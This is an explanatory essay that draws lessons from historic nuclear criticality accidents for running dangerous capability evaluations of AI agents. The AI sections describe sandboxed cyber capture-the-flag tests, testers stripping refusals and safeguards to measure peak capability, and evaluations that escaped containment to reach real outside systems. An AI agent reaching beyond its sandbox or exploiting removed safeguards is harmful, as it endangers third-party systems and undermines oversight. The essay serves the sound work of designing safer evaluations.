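# Lessons from laboratory criticality accidents for running dangerous capability evaluations

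## Criticality accidents and dangerous capability evaluations

A criticality accident is an unplanned nuclear chain reaction in fissile material, usually enriched uranium or plutonium. It releases a burst of neutrons and gamma rays that can fatally injure a person standing beside it, often without damaging the equipment. Such accidents have happened in plants that process nuclear fuel and during critical experiments, in which physicists bring fissile material to or near the point of a self-sustaining reaction to measure it. Two of the earliest accidents killed the Los Alamos physicists Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, in 1945 and 1946.

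A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as break into computer systems or help someone make a pathogen. AI developers and government institutes run these tests to find out what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. In 2026, several of these tests reached real computer systems outside the test, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Nuclear laboratories have had eighty years to work out rules for measuring a hazard at close range, while AI laboratories have had only a few.

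### Chain reactions and the multiplication factor

When a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron, it can split. This process, called fission, releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Each new neutron may split another nucleus, escape the material, or be absorbed by a nucleus without splitting it. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is below 1, the system is subcritical and a chain reaction dies away. If k is exactly 1, the system is critical and the reaction sustains itself at a steady level. If k is above 1, the system is supercritical and the reaction grows. A power reactor running at steady output is critical, so the term does not in itself imply danger.

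Growth compounds, so a starting population N₀ becomes N₀ × kⁿ after n generations. In the US Department of Energy training text *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, 1,000 neutrons at k = 1.002 become 1,105 after 50 generations. At k = 0.998, about 905 would remain. Both changes are small, and whether they are alarming depends on how long a generation lasts.

### Delayed neutrons and prompt criticality

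Nearly all fission neutrons are "prompt", meaning they appear almost at the instant of the split. A small fraction, 0.65 percent for uranium-235 and 0.21 percent for plutonium-239, comes from the decay of fission fragments, on average about 12.5 seconds later. *Generation Time*, an extract from an older handbook in the Energy Department's series, calculates the effect of these delayed neutrons on a reactor whose prompt neutrons take 0.00005 seconds per generation. The average generation time is 0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5, or about 0.0813 seconds. The 10 percent growth in the earlier example therefore takes about four seconds, which gives an operator time to insert a control rod. With prompt neutrons alone, it would take 2.5 milliseconds, and the 20,000 generations in one second would multiply the population by about 2 × 10¹⁷.

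The slower pace lasts only while the reaction needs delayed neutrons to sustain itself. Once k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed fraction, prompt neutrons can sustain the growth by themselves. This state is called prompt criticality, and the ordinary steady state at k = 1 is called delayed criticality. The step between them is one "dollar" of reactivity (a measure of distance from k = 1), and a hundredth of a dollar is a "cent". Adding a dollar at k = 1 raises k to only about 1.0065 for uranium-235 and 1.0021 for plutonium-239, so plutonium leaves about a third as much room for error.

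A training page from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives an example beyond that line, with k at 1.012 and a neutron lifetime of 60 millionths of a second. The neutron population rises more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second, and if nothing intervened, it would rise by a factor of about 7 × 10⁸⁶ in one second.

A runaway chain reaction always limits its own growth. Heat expands a metal core, and in a solution the fissions create tiny gas bubbles. Either change lets more neutrons escape, which lowers the multiplication factor, k. A rapid, unplanned rise in power like this is called an excursion. It typically appears as a sharp spike, sometimes followed by a lower plateau or further spikes. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) likens the effects of accidents in processing plants to those of a small chemical explosion on a laboratory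 bench, which endangers the people nearby and hardly anyone else.

The power spike in a criticality accident comes too fast for the people present to stop it. McLaughlin and colleagues give a reconstruction of a 1954 accident at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which the spike developed in only about 0.07 seconds after a uranium solution became prompt critical. A person takes roughly 0.2 seconds to begin responding to a signal. By the time someone knocks an assembly apart, the first burst is over, though doing so can still cut short whatever follows.

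### How reflectors and bodies raise k

The value of k depends on both the fissile material and its surroundings. DOE gives an example that follows 1,000 neutrons through one generation of a reactor running steadily at k = 1. Extra fissions caused by fast neutrons first raise the number to 1,040. Of these, 140 leak out while still fast, nuclei absorb 180 as the neutrons slow down, another 100 leak out once slow, and materials other than fuel absorb 125. The fuel absorbs the remaining 495, and the resulting fissions produce the next 1,000. Leakage removes 240 of the 1,040 neutrons, or nearly a quarter.

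A reflector is material outside the core that scatters some of those neutrons back in. Suppose it returns ten of the 140 fast ones and everything else stays in proportion. The next generation then has 1,011 neutrons instead of 1,000, so k is about 1.011, which is past prompt criticality for uranium-235.

Graphite, beryllium and tungsten carbide are good neutron reflectors. Water and paraffin are too, because they are rich in hydrogen. The human body is mostly water, so a person who leans over an assembly or puts a hand beside it reflects some escaping neutrons back and raises k. An arrangement that is subcritical in an empty room may therefore be closer to criticality, or past it, with people gathered around it.

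Shape has a similar effect because it determines how much surface neutrons can escape through. McLaughlin and colleagues report that in a wide, shallow tank of uranium solution at Oak Ridge in 1956, delayed and prompt criticality differed by an estimated one millimeter of depth. A wave in the liquid was probably enough to cause that accident.

### The record of accidents

The Los Alamos scientist William Stratton compiled the first version of *A Review of Criticality Accidents* in 1967. Three American and three Russian specialists wrote the 2000 revision, which added 19 Russian accidents and one in Japan. The publishers delayed printing to include the Japanese accident, which happened at a fuel plant in Tokaimura in September 1999, when the text was nearly ready. The revision leaves out excursions in large power reactors.

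McLaughlin and colleagues describe 60 accidents. Twenty-two were process accidents, which happened in plants that handle fissile material and where no chain reaction is intended. These killed nine people. The other 38 happened in research reactors or critical experiments and killed twelve. Of the 38, 33 took place in facilities where staff were investigating the properties of the assemblies themselves. Those 33 accidents killed nine of the twelve, and the 1961 accident at the SL-1 reactor in Idaho killed the other three. These counts don't show which kind of work was more dangerous, because they leave out how many experiments and plant operations ended without incident.

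The two groups differ in what people were trying to do. Plant operators aim to keep every vessel well away from criticality. They are usually not experts in its physics, and they may work within arm's length of material that could become critical. Experimenters usually are experts, and they plan to reach the critical state, so modern facilities put them behind shielding or at a distance. In a history of the field included in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, course notes compiled by Schlesser (1992), the Los Alamos physicist Hugh Paxton recalled that wartime urgency led staff to do the early experiments by hand. Experimenters switched to remote control only after the second death.

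McLaughlin and colleagues warn that accidents in experiments, where criticality is expected, add little directly to the safety of plants, where it is not. The same caution applies to using plant accidents to make experiments safer. Experiments are the closer parallel to AI testing, since an evaluator also sets out to find the dangerous condition. The plant accidents are more relevant to how organizations let their controls weaken.

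Around 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union were each having about one process accident a year. After the mid-1960s, the frequency fell to about one every ten years. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last criticality accident in the United States to 1978 and the last reported anywhere to 1999.

### Reading a radiation dose

Accounts of these accidents give doses in two older units, the rad and the rem. The rad measures the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. The rem adjusts that figure for the type of radiation, because neutrons do more biological damage than gamma rays for the same energy. In modern units, 100 rad is one gray and 100 rem is one sievert. The cases below, all from McLaughlin and colleagues, give a sense of scale.

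| Estimated dose (rem) | Person and accident | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or less | Staff behind thick shielding, Oak Ridge, 1954 | Insignificant exposure |
| 37 to 360 | Seven others in the room, Los Alamos, 1946 | Survived the accident |
| 510 | Experimenter, Los Alamos, 1945 | Died after 28 days |
| 700 to 800 | Two staff, Kurchatov Institute, Moscow, 1971 | Survived with long-term health effects |
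| 2,000 | Supervisor, Kurchatov Institute, 1971 | Died after 15 days |
| 2,100 | Experimenter, Los Alamos, 1946 | Died after 9 days |
| 6,000 | Technician, Kurchatov Institute, 1971 | Died after 5 days |

As a rough guide, a dose of a few hundred rem is life-threatening, and a few thousand rem kills within days or weeks. The boundary is not sharp, since a dose of 510 rem was fatal in 1945, while physicians in 1971 saved two people who had received more. These doses are reconstructed, and a single figure can leave out that one side of the body received far more radiation than the other.

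### What a dangerous capability evaluation measures

Nuclear experimenters can track a single quantity, k, with a known danger point, but AI evaluators have no equivalent. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, offers a working definition in the institute's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). He considers a capability dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. He pictures a gate, the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible, and a ladder made of the money, skill, materials and access an actor already has, to which a model can add rungs. The useful measurement is therefore the difference between what a given novice, expert or state can do with the model and without it.

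In biology, a test score can be a poor measure of the harm a model could enable. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed multi-stage work. Models have improved a good deal since then, but writing a plan is still different from completing an experiment, and an evaluator can avoid the danger of the experiment by testing only the plan.

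Computer intrusion has no such stopping point. The whole act takes place in software, so the most direct test is to have the model attack a practice target. This makes cyber evaluations informative, but also the most likely to escape the test environment.

### How testers run an agent in a sandbox

A cyber evaluation usually tests an agent, an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line or a browser. Testers place the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine what it can reach, and often set it a capture-the-flag task. The sandbox contains a deliberately vulnerable program or machine, with a piece of secret text, called the flag, hidden inside. The agent receives a description of the task and proposes a command. Software around the model runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next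 command. This repeats until the agent submits the right flag or runs out of its allotted steps, time or money. Scoring is simple because it only requires checking whether the submitted flag matches.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-source models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, and Intercode, which has 79 tasks. They examined how results depend on the set-up, for example by removing some of the agent's tools or adding instructions to reason step by step. They also checked whether the agent kept to the objective, gave up, stated falsehoods or failed to call its tools correctly. A low score can result from a badly formed command as well as from a lack of skill, so it measures the model together with its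 tools and instructions.

The same equipment determines what the agent can access. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of containment in these tests, traces a path from the task to the agent, then to the execution environment and the systems beyond it. It criticizes evaluations for treating the agent's tools, its privileges and the controls on outgoing traffic as background detail. These facts are central to a safety review, much as the surroundings of a fissile core help determine its neutron multiplication factor, k.

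Some designs build the limits into the tasks. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026), all 30 security tasks are local, contain defects already known to the testers, and never involve third-party systems. In one group of tasks, the agent must prove that it can trigger a flaw, and it succeeds only if its evidence is in a form that nobody could reuse against an outside target.

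### Why testers remove safeguards

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and release them with safeguards, the filters and monitors that block harmful use. Both interfere with capability tests. An agent that refuses to attack the practice target scores zero, the same as one that tries and fails. Yet a determined user may find a way around the refusals, and anyone who can download a model's weights can try to remove them. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do therefore has reason to switch the protections off. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* compares standard models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with derivatives whose refusals have been weakened or removed.

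Testing a model without safeguards provides little evidence about the product that ordinary users receive, though testing it with safeguards as well would solve this. The safety risk is harder to avoid. If a released model is ordered to break into a computer, it may refuse, or a filter may stop it. In the test, the agent is told to attack with those barriers removed, so the sandbox must also prevent harm that they might have stopped.

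Critical experiments involve a similar trade. A processing plant protects its workers by keeping its vessels subcritical by a margin, but an experimenter who wants to find the critical point has to use up that margin. In both fields, testers approach a hazard to measure it and give up some of the usual protection because it would hide the result. This comparison is an inference from two separate records, and it concerns how the tests are arranged, since the hazards themselves behave quite differently. It draws attention to the remaining protection, which is distance and shielding for the nuclear experimenter and mostly the sandbox for the AI evaluator.

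## Accidents in experiments assembled by hand

Los Alamos did its first critical experiments by hand partly because of wartime urgency. The laboratory also had no remote-control mechanism that it considered reliable, according to *What Has Happened to the Survivors* (Hempelmann, Lushbaugh and Voelz, 1979), and the scientists in charge feared that a failure in one could cause a small nuclear explosion. They expected a careful person to be safer. For a while this seemed right, since staff completed hundreds of these experiments with negligible exposure.

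Between 1945 and 1997, four accidents killed five people who were putting assemblies together at close range. Three conditions recur: having hands on the assembly, working alone, and trusting a figure that nobody has checked. The 1997 accident at Sarov, in Russia, combined all three, which makes them easy to treat as one problem, but each needs a different remedy. Distance protects people if an assembly goes critical, a qualified partner can object to a bad plan, and an independent measurement or calculation can expose a wrong number. An AI laboratory deciding which nuclear rules to borrow needs to know which of these safeguards were missing in each accident.

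### Harry Daghlian, Los Alamos, 1945

On 21 August 1945, Daghlian was testing how a surrounding stack of tungsten carbide bricks affected a plutonium sphere slightly too small to sustain a chain reaction by itself. Two similar experiments had gone well that day, and the next was scheduled for the next morning, but Daghlian began it at 9:55 that night. According to Hempelmann and colleagues, the only other person in the laboratory was a military guard, who sat 10 to 12 feet away with his back to the assembly, reading a newspaper.

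As Daghlian moved the last brick over the stack, the neutron counters showed that adding it would make the assembly supercritical, so he started to pull it back. The brick slipped and fell onto the center of the stack, which took the assembly past prompt criticality. He pushed the brick off at once and began taking the stack apart. He estimated that he stayed near the stack for at least ten minutes.

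McLaughlin and colleagues put the burst at about 10¹⁶ fissions. At roughly 200 million electronvolts per fission, that is about 320 kilojoules, enough to bring a liter of cool water close to boiling. The core's thin nickel coating did not break. Hempelmann and colleagues write that Daghlian lived for 24 days, while McLaughlin and colleagues say 28. The guard received about 50 rem, roughly a tenth of Daghlian's dose. The guard was healthy for nearly three decades and died of acute leukemia in 1978, at 62. There are too few cases to tell whether the radiation caused it.

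Neither account mentions a written rule that Daghlian broke, apart from the schedule he ignored. Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, retells the early Los Alamos accidents as a modern incident report and blames management for having no effective safety controls or suitable procedures. The laboratory had already had a criticality accident in June 1945, when a uranium assembly in water went critical and gave three people significant doses.

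Daghlian did not have a qualified partner, since the guard was not helping and could not have judged the experiment. A partner might not have saved him, because nobody could have caught the brick in time and Daghlian had already noticed the danger that a second observer would have been watching for. But a colleague might have objected earlier to starting at night, or to carrying a heavy piece of reflector directly over a nearly critical core.

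After his death, Los Alamos adopted a rule against doing hazardous experiments alone. Staff repeated the experiment on 2 October to estimate his dose. The repeat produced about 6 × 10¹⁵ fissions and reached about 60 cents above delayed criticality, so it stayed below prompt criticality.

### Louis Slotin, Los Alamos, 1946

Nine months later, on 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin received a fatal dose of radiation from the same core in a room full of people. He was demonstrating a critical assembly, and nobody needed a measurement from it. Slotin was about to leave for the atomic bomb tests at Bikini, and his successor, Alvin Graves, had asked for the demonstration.

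The physicist Raemer Schreiber was in the room on other business and wrote a report a week later, which Malenfant reprints. By his account, the demonstration was arranged on the spot. Slotin first said that he lacked the right materials, then remembered that plutonium cores were there for Schreiber's own checks and offered to do the demonstration "in about two minutes" once the checks were finished. The closest the report comes to a prior warning is Schreiber's reply that he would leave if Slotin did it in two minutes but would stay if it took half an hour. Schreiber explained that he had not meant this seriously, because everyone trusted Slotin's ability and judgment.

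This time the reflector consisted of beryllium shells, and the core rested in the lower one. Slotin held the upper shell with his left thumb in a hole at the top. He let one edge touch the lower shell and propped up the opposite edge on the tip of a screwdriver. Two or three minutes after he began, the screwdriver slipped and the shells closed. Schreiber, working about 15 feet away, turned at a noise or sudden movement, saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. In the same instant Slotin threw the upper shell off.

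That movement ended the reaction. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the assembly was closed for less than half a second, compared with perhaps several seconds in Daghlian's accident, and produced about 3 × 10¹⁵ fissions, less than a third as many. But *The Slotin Accident*, a page from the Los Alamos historical society, describes Slotin as hunched over the assembly. His dose was about four times Daghlian's, and he died nine days later.

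The rule against working alone, adopted after Daghlian's death, did not prevent this accident because Slotin had others with him. In arguing that Slotin had not been criminally negligent, Schreiber wrote that the observers, "by their silence, agreed to the procedure." But by his own account, he was busy with other equipment and was not following closely, since he assumed that Slotin had done this before and knew how far he could go. Graves was there to learn, and two others were running the instruments. None of them had the task of deciding whether the demonstration should go ahead. Malenfant more plausibly calls it a spur-of-the-moment experiment in a cluttered room, with people present who had no part in it.

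Accounts also differ over the safeguards. Schreiber wrote that Slotin had provided wedges to keep the upper shell from dropping. Hempelmann and colleagues wrote that he removed the spacers and used the screwdriver instead. Both accounts can be true if the safety device was on the table but no longer between the shells.

The sources also disagree about whether the guard, Patrick Cleary, was in the room, though he probably was. Malenfant's summary places him outside, but Schreiber's report places him near the assembly table, and *The Slotin Accident* quotes an account in which Cleary sees the flash and feels the heat. McLaughlin and colleagues likewise count eight people in the room.

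Of the seven survivors, Graves received the highest dose, though he stood behind Slotin, whose body partly shielded him. He recovered and went back to work, had a heart attack nine years later and died of another in 1966, at 54. Hempelmann and colleagues suspect that radiation had damaged his thyroid and that this contributed.

### Two specialists, Chelyabinsk-70, 1968

By 1968 the Soviet weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70, in the Urals, had neutron instruments, written rules and a machine that could separate an assembly automatically. But the machine could not remotely lower the top half of a heavy uranium reflector onto the core, so staff had to stand nearby and use an overhead hoist.

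On Friday 5 April, two specialists helped build an assembly with an empty cavity at its center. They stayed into the evening to build it again with a polyethylene sphere filling the cavity, for a study of how such a sphere affects a reactor's behavior. The senior man worked the hoist from a hand-held controller about 1.7 meters from the assembly. His junior colleague stood half a meter from the assembly's center, guiding the descending reflector with both hands. Just before the reflector touched the core, the assembly went past prompt criticality.

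The senior specialist had expected the polyethylene to make little difference, but it is rich in hydrogen, which slows neutrons and makes them more likely to cause fission. After the accident he wrote in his log that its contribution had "exceeded the expected magnitude." He had guessed its size, but following the rules would have protected both men from a wrong guess. The table below compares the investigators' findings, as reported by McLaughlin and colleagues, with the requirements.

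| Requirement | That evening |
|---|---|
| Keep the lower half of the reflector 20 mm above its bottom stop during assembly | It was at 90 mm, left over from the daytime run |
| Have an instrument running to warn of rising neutron multiplication | It was still off after the daytime run |
| Have a third specialist in the control room | The control room was empty |
| Have a health physicist (a radiation protection specialist) present | Nobody had told the health physicist about the evening run |
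| Assume that every unmeasured system is critical | The senior specialist relied on his own estimate |

The investigators named the position of the lower reflector as the primary cause. At 90 millimeters, it left a gap of 30 millimeters below the core, while the rule would have left 100. The plastic's effect was unexpected, but the additional 70 millimeters were meant as a safety margin for unexpected effects.

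No one could have reacted in time. The upper reflector was coming down at about 100 millimeters per second, which added about 40 dollars of reactivity per second. At that rate, the one-dollar step from delayed to prompt criticality takes a fortieth of a second, during which the reflector moves 2.5 millimeters. The emergency system dropped the lower half of the reflector and ended the reaction, but only after about 6 × 10¹⁶ fissions.

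Both men stayed conscious, reported the accident and called an ambulance, and the senior specialist estimated their doses. The junior specialist had received 20 to 40 sieverts (2,000 to 4,000 rem) and died after three days. The senior specialist had received 5 to 10 sieverts and died after 54 days.

The two men had been qualified to handle fissile material for ten and six years, and both knew how to carry out the procedure. The investigators blamed overconfidence and haste, noting that both men had theater tickets for that evening. They also faulted managers and health physics staff for insufficient control. The two worked together, but the senior man had written the evening's procedure himself and the junior man had his hands full. The rules also called for people to monitor the assembly from a distance, but none were present.

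### A lone expert, Sarov, 1997

The Russian Federal Nuclear Centre at Sarov, formerly Arzamas-16, used a machine designed to keep people away from the dangerous step. A technician built the lower part of an assembly on a movable table, and then part of the upper reflector on a separate support. Everyone left the hall, and operators behind thick concrete then brought the parts together. According to the IAEA's *The Criticality Accident in Sarov* (2001), the procedures for hand assembly also required a supervisor in the hall, a neutron source at the center of the core, and a detector that clicked audibly.

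On 17 June 1997, an experimenter was alone in the hall. *Evaluation of the 17 June 1997 Criticality Accident at Arzamas-16* (Klein, 1998) names him as A. N. Zakharov. He had carried out several hundred criticality experiments. That morning he was rebuilding a uranium core with a copper reflector that had performed safely in 1972, using dimensions from the original logbook. When he copied the reflector's outside diameter, he wrote a 6 where the logbook had a 0, so his figure was 60 millimeters too large. McLaughlin and colleagues add that he had not completed the required paperwork.

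Other people had probably already seen the wrong figure. Klein reproduces a list of 30 past experiments that Zakharov and seven colleagues had sent to Los Alamos in mid-May as candidates for an international handbook of criticality data. The entry for a copper-reflected uranium core contains the incorrect diameter. On 11 June, six days before the accident, a Los Alamos scientist repeated the figure in a reply selecting seven of the experiments. Klein only suspected that Zakharov was rebuilding the copper-reflected experiment, but the dimensions that McLaughlin and colleagues later published match the entry. Nobody handling the list was reviewing the safety of a new run, so several people could read the figure without anyone checking it.

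Zakharov had another clue that something was wrong. The copper shells came in standard sizes, and the largest was 7 millimeters smaller than the figure in his notes, but he used it anyway. When he had completed the lower half, the core had far more reflector around it than in 1972. As he reached over to position the first upper copper shell, it slipped from his rubber-gloved hand and fell onto the assembly, which went past prompt criticality.

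The IAEA describes the slip but leaves direct causes outside its scope, while McLaughlin and colleagues treat the experimenter's misjudgment of the assembly as the main cause. Misjudgment is a more convincing explanation than the slip, because the shell would have ended up in much the same place if he had set it down gently, though perhaps slowly enough for a detector to warn him.

The scram dropped the table as designed, but this did not end the reaction because the shell was already resting on the assembly and the two went down together. Zakharov saw a flash, left the hall, closed the door and reported the accident. He told colleagues that he expected to die. After the first burst, the assembly settled at a steady output, which McLaughlin and colleagues estimate at 480 watts, and ran for six and a half days.

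Ending the reaction took planning, because any large object brought near the assembly would raise its power. Specialists tested ideas on models in a nearby building and used a robot to clear other nuclear material from the hall. They then used the overhead crane to lower a suction device over the assembly. Neutron output rose about fourfold as the device came down. Early on 24 June, the device lifted most of the assembly away, and the output fell to background.

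Zakharov's dosimeter, worn on his upper chest, recorded about 4,500 rad from neutrons and 350 from gamma rays. His average neutron dose over the whole body was about 1,400 rad, and the estimates for his hands exceed 150,000 rad. He died about 66 hours after the accident.

The two main accounts differ on several physical details. McLaughlin and colleagues put the accident at 10:40, the first spike at 4 × 10¹⁵ fissions and the later core temperature at 865°C. The IAEA gives 10:50, 2 × 10¹⁶ fissions and 200 to 300°C. None of these differences changes the explanation of what went wrong. Klein's claim that Zakharov had left out the neutron source would matter more if true, because without a source the detectors would have had little to register. McLaughlin and colleagues, who wrote later and with Russian co-authors, are better informed, and they place a source at the center of the core.

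Overconfidence may explain why such an experienced man ignored rules he knew. McLaughlin and colleagues write that he was confident he was recreating a proven assembly, and the IAEA reports that he thought the system was familiar and expected no problems. Klein adds that the man's managers let him work from an old handwritten notebook without a peer review, and that he may have counted on the table to drop if anything went wrong.

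Klein also thinks he was hurrying to earn extra money. The handbook project's contract with the center, worth about $25,000, paid for writing up old experiments, not for running new ones. Klein relied on press reports and second-hand accounts before the official findings were available, so the financial motive is much less certain than his confidence.

That confidence is enough to explain most of what he did. Paperwork, a supervisor and an independent calculation can look like formalities when an experiment has already worked once, but they were the steps most likely to reveal that this experiment differed from the earlier one. Klein notes that a peer reviewer would have asked for an estimate of the new experiment's reactivity.

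The center's rules and engineering controls had seemed adequate, but the experimenter still worked alone. The IAEA concluded that no organization can be sure its staff will always follow procedures, so it recommended effective engineering controls wherever a serious accident is possible, and automation where feasible.

### Separating the three conditions

In *A Brief History of Nuclear Criticality Accidents in Russia*, Vargo (1999) likened the Sarov accident to the early ones at Los Alamos because people handled the components by hand in each case. The other conditions differed. The table also includes two accidents, taken from the review by McLaughlin and colleagues, in which operators closed the assembly by remote control.

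| Accident | Hands on the assembly | No qualified partner | Unchecked figure | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1945 | Yes | Yes | No | 510 rem, fatal |
| Los Alamos, 1946 | Yes | No | No | 2,100 rem, fatal |
| Chelyabinsk-70, 1968 | Yes | No | Yes | 2,000 to 4,000 rem, fatal |
| Sarov, 1997 | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 4,850 rad at the chest, fatal |
| Los Alamos, 1952 | No | No | Yes | None |
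| Sarov, 1953 | No | Yes | Yes | 1.6 rad, on entering the room later |

All the fatal accidents happened during hands-on work, which explains the deaths better than it explains the errors. McLaughlin and colleagues describe 15 accidents with metal assemblies of this general kind. People were handling the equipment in five of them, including the four fatal ones. In the fifth, at Sarov in 1963, two men making unauthorized adjustments received about 370 and 550 rem and survived. Nobody received a significant dose in the other ten, though some of the bursts were far larger. At Livermore, California, in 1963, an assembly in a heavily shielded vault produced nearly 40 times as many fissions as Daghlian's. Part of the uranium melted and burned, but no dose exceeded 0.12 rem.

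A person could receive a fatal dose without touching the assembly, as the senior specialist at Chelyabinsk-70 did from 1.7 meters away. Being close also made slips more dangerous. In all four fatal accidents the last piece of reflector came down from above, and in three of them someone dropped it or lost hold of it, so its fall completed the assembly.

Working alone could explain only two of the four accidents. Daghlian was alone except for a guard and Zakharov was entirely alone, but Slotin had seven people around him and the Chelyabinsk specialists were working together. A ban on solo work would have stopped Daghlian from starting that night. Such a ban did not stop Zakharov, who broke it, and Slotin had his accident while complying with one. Having other people present also puts them at risk if they stand within range. The seven people with Slotin could not prevent the accident, and all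 of them received a dose.

At Chelyabinsk-70 and Sarov, the experimenters relied on unchecked figures and mistakenly believed that they were well short of criticality. Better calculations would not have helped the two men who died at Los Alamos, because neither accident involved a wrong number. Daghlian's counters were right, and earlier work had already shown that Slotin's assembly would go critical if the shells closed.

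The two accidents with remotely operated assemblies involved similar mistakes but killed no one. At Sarov in 1953, an operator working alone, against the rules, fitted 5-millimeter stops where the plan called for 10, and part of the plutonium core melted. At Los Alamos in 1952, a team tried to close an assembly with too many uranium plates because two people had independently made the same computational error, so the second calculation did not catch the first. The team had also not plotted its earlier measurements on a graph, as the regulations required. The graph would have clearly shown that the assembly was unsafe.

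## Accidents after departures from procedure

The men who died at Chelyabinsk-70 and Sarov had broken rules that they knew. Accident reports usually call this a violation of procedure, but the phrase covers several kinds of behavior. In procedural drift, people gradually replace an approved procedure with an unapproved practice that has so far caused no harm. The new practice becomes the normal way to work, and newcomers may never learn another. An improvised act is a single departure that someone decides on during the job, often to get around a problem or skip a tedious step. A plain mistake differs from both because the person means to follow the procedure but gets something wrong.

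A manager who watches ordinary work can notice gradual drift from procedure weeks or years before an accident, but an improvised act may last only minutes. The manager can do little about improvisation except make sure beforehand that people know when to stop and ask.

Accidents at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, involved several kinds of departure from procedure. In March 1953, the plant's rules limited each storage vessel to 500 grams of plutonium and required certain vessels to stay empty. On the day of an accident that month, staff openly recorded in the shift log that three vessels were over the limit and two of the forbidden vessels were in use, which suggests that they no longer treated the rules as binding. Someone had also moved five liters of solution without recording it, and because of this omission a planned transfer went past the critical point. In December 1965,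 an operator telephoned the laboratory for the uranium content of batch 1726 but received the figure for batch 1826, which was about 138 times lower. The operator then loaded a vessel with more than seven times its limit, believing that the load was safe. McLaughlin and colleagues describe both accidents but do not sort them this way, and many of their cases fit more than one kind.

### Tokaimura, 1999

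The Japanese company JCO ran a fuel plant in Tokaimura, northeast of Tokyo. The plant mostly processed uranium enriched to 5 percent or less for commercial power reactors, but JCO occasionally filled special orders in a small separate building. In September 1999, three workers there were preparing a solution of uranium enriched to 18.8 percent for Joyo, an experimental fast reactor. At that enrichment, the procedures limited each batch to 2.4 kilograms of uranium.

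McLaughlin and colleagues describe the licensed process, in which workers were to use a dissolution tank to dissolve a batch of uranium oxide powder in nitric acid, pass the solution to narrow storage columns, and fill four-liter bottles from there. The columns' narrow shape let enough neutrons escape to keep the solution well below criticality.

JCO began departing from this process long before 1999, partly to satisfy its customer. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Judgement on JCO Criticality Accident*, an article from a group that campaigns against nuclear power, traces the changes to 1986. The state corporation that ran Joyo wanted the solution in uniform lots of 40 liters, because one test could then cover a whole lot. Each lot was about six batches, so JCO had to find a way to mix batches that the safety limit required it to keep separate.

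The table combines that chronology with details from McLaughlin and colleagues, a review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2000), and Kobayashi and Tamura's *Accident caused due to a critical phenomenon of nuclear fission*, an entry in a Japanese database of industrial failures.

| When | Practice | Reason | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1986 | Blending batches across several small steel cans | The customer wanted uniform lots | JCO devised it, and the government's safety review did not cover it |
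| 1990s | Mixing a whole lot in a storage column | The dissolution tank was awkward for filling the final containers | JCO made the change without the regulator's permission |
| By 1999 | Dissolving powder in 10-liter steel buckets | It saved about an hour | JCO's manufacturing and quality assurance divisions, but not its safety division |
| Day before the accident | Mixing a whole lot in the precipitation tank | The tank had a stirrer and was easier to empty | Oral consent from someone who misunderstood the solution's concentration |

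JCO never sent its revised written procedure to the government regulator. According to the NRC, company spokesmen told the media that JCO had known the regulator would reject it. The regulator had not inspected the plant since 1992, so it had little chance of finding out about the revision.

Accounts differ over the storage column. The World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999* and McLaughlin and colleagues treat it as part of the licensed process, but Nuke Info Tokyo reports that the safety review never examined mixing there. The license may have allowed workers to mix a single batch in the column but not a full lot.

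The last change, to the precipitation tank, was much more dangerous. The drain on the storage columns was only about 10 centimeters above the floor, which made it hard to fill the bottles. The precipitation tank was more convenient, but it was 45 centimeters wide, and the rules allowed only one batch in it. Its jacket of cooling water also reflected neutrons back into the solution. Nuke Info Tokyo notes that this was the only one of the three mixing methods to use a vessel whose shape was likely to allow criticality. Nobody had tried the tank for this purpose before, but over the years the company had become used to choosing vessels for convenience without asking its safety staff.

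The workers poured four batches into the tank through a funnel on 29 September and continued the next morning. At about 10:35, near the end of the seventh batch, the solution went critical and almost certainly exceeded prompt criticality. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), from the Japanese government's investigation, puts the uranium in the tank at about 16.6 kilograms, nearly seven times the limit. The same 45 liters of solution would have stayed far below criticality in the storage columns.

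The reaction lasted about 20 hours, until teams of JCO employees emptied the water jacket. The first burst probably produced only 2 or 3 percent of the 2.5 × 10¹⁸ total fissions.

Investigators estimated the workers' doses in gray equivalents, each roughly 100 rem. The worker holding the funnel received 16 to 20 gray equivalents and died after 82 days. The worker pouring received 6 to 10 and died after 210 days. A third, at a desk a few meters away, received 1 to 4.5 and left the hospital almost three months later. About 200 people living nearby had to leave their homes, and none received more than 2.5 rem.

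Commercial pressure may have contributed to the accident. The NRC points to falling profits, the dismissal of about a third of the workforce within the previous year, and pressure to meet the order's schedule. A JCO spokesman said the crew had been in a little bit of a hurry. But the Los Angeles Times' *Shortcomings Surface at Nuclear Site*, which quotes him, gives the delivery deadline as 30 November, two months after the accident.

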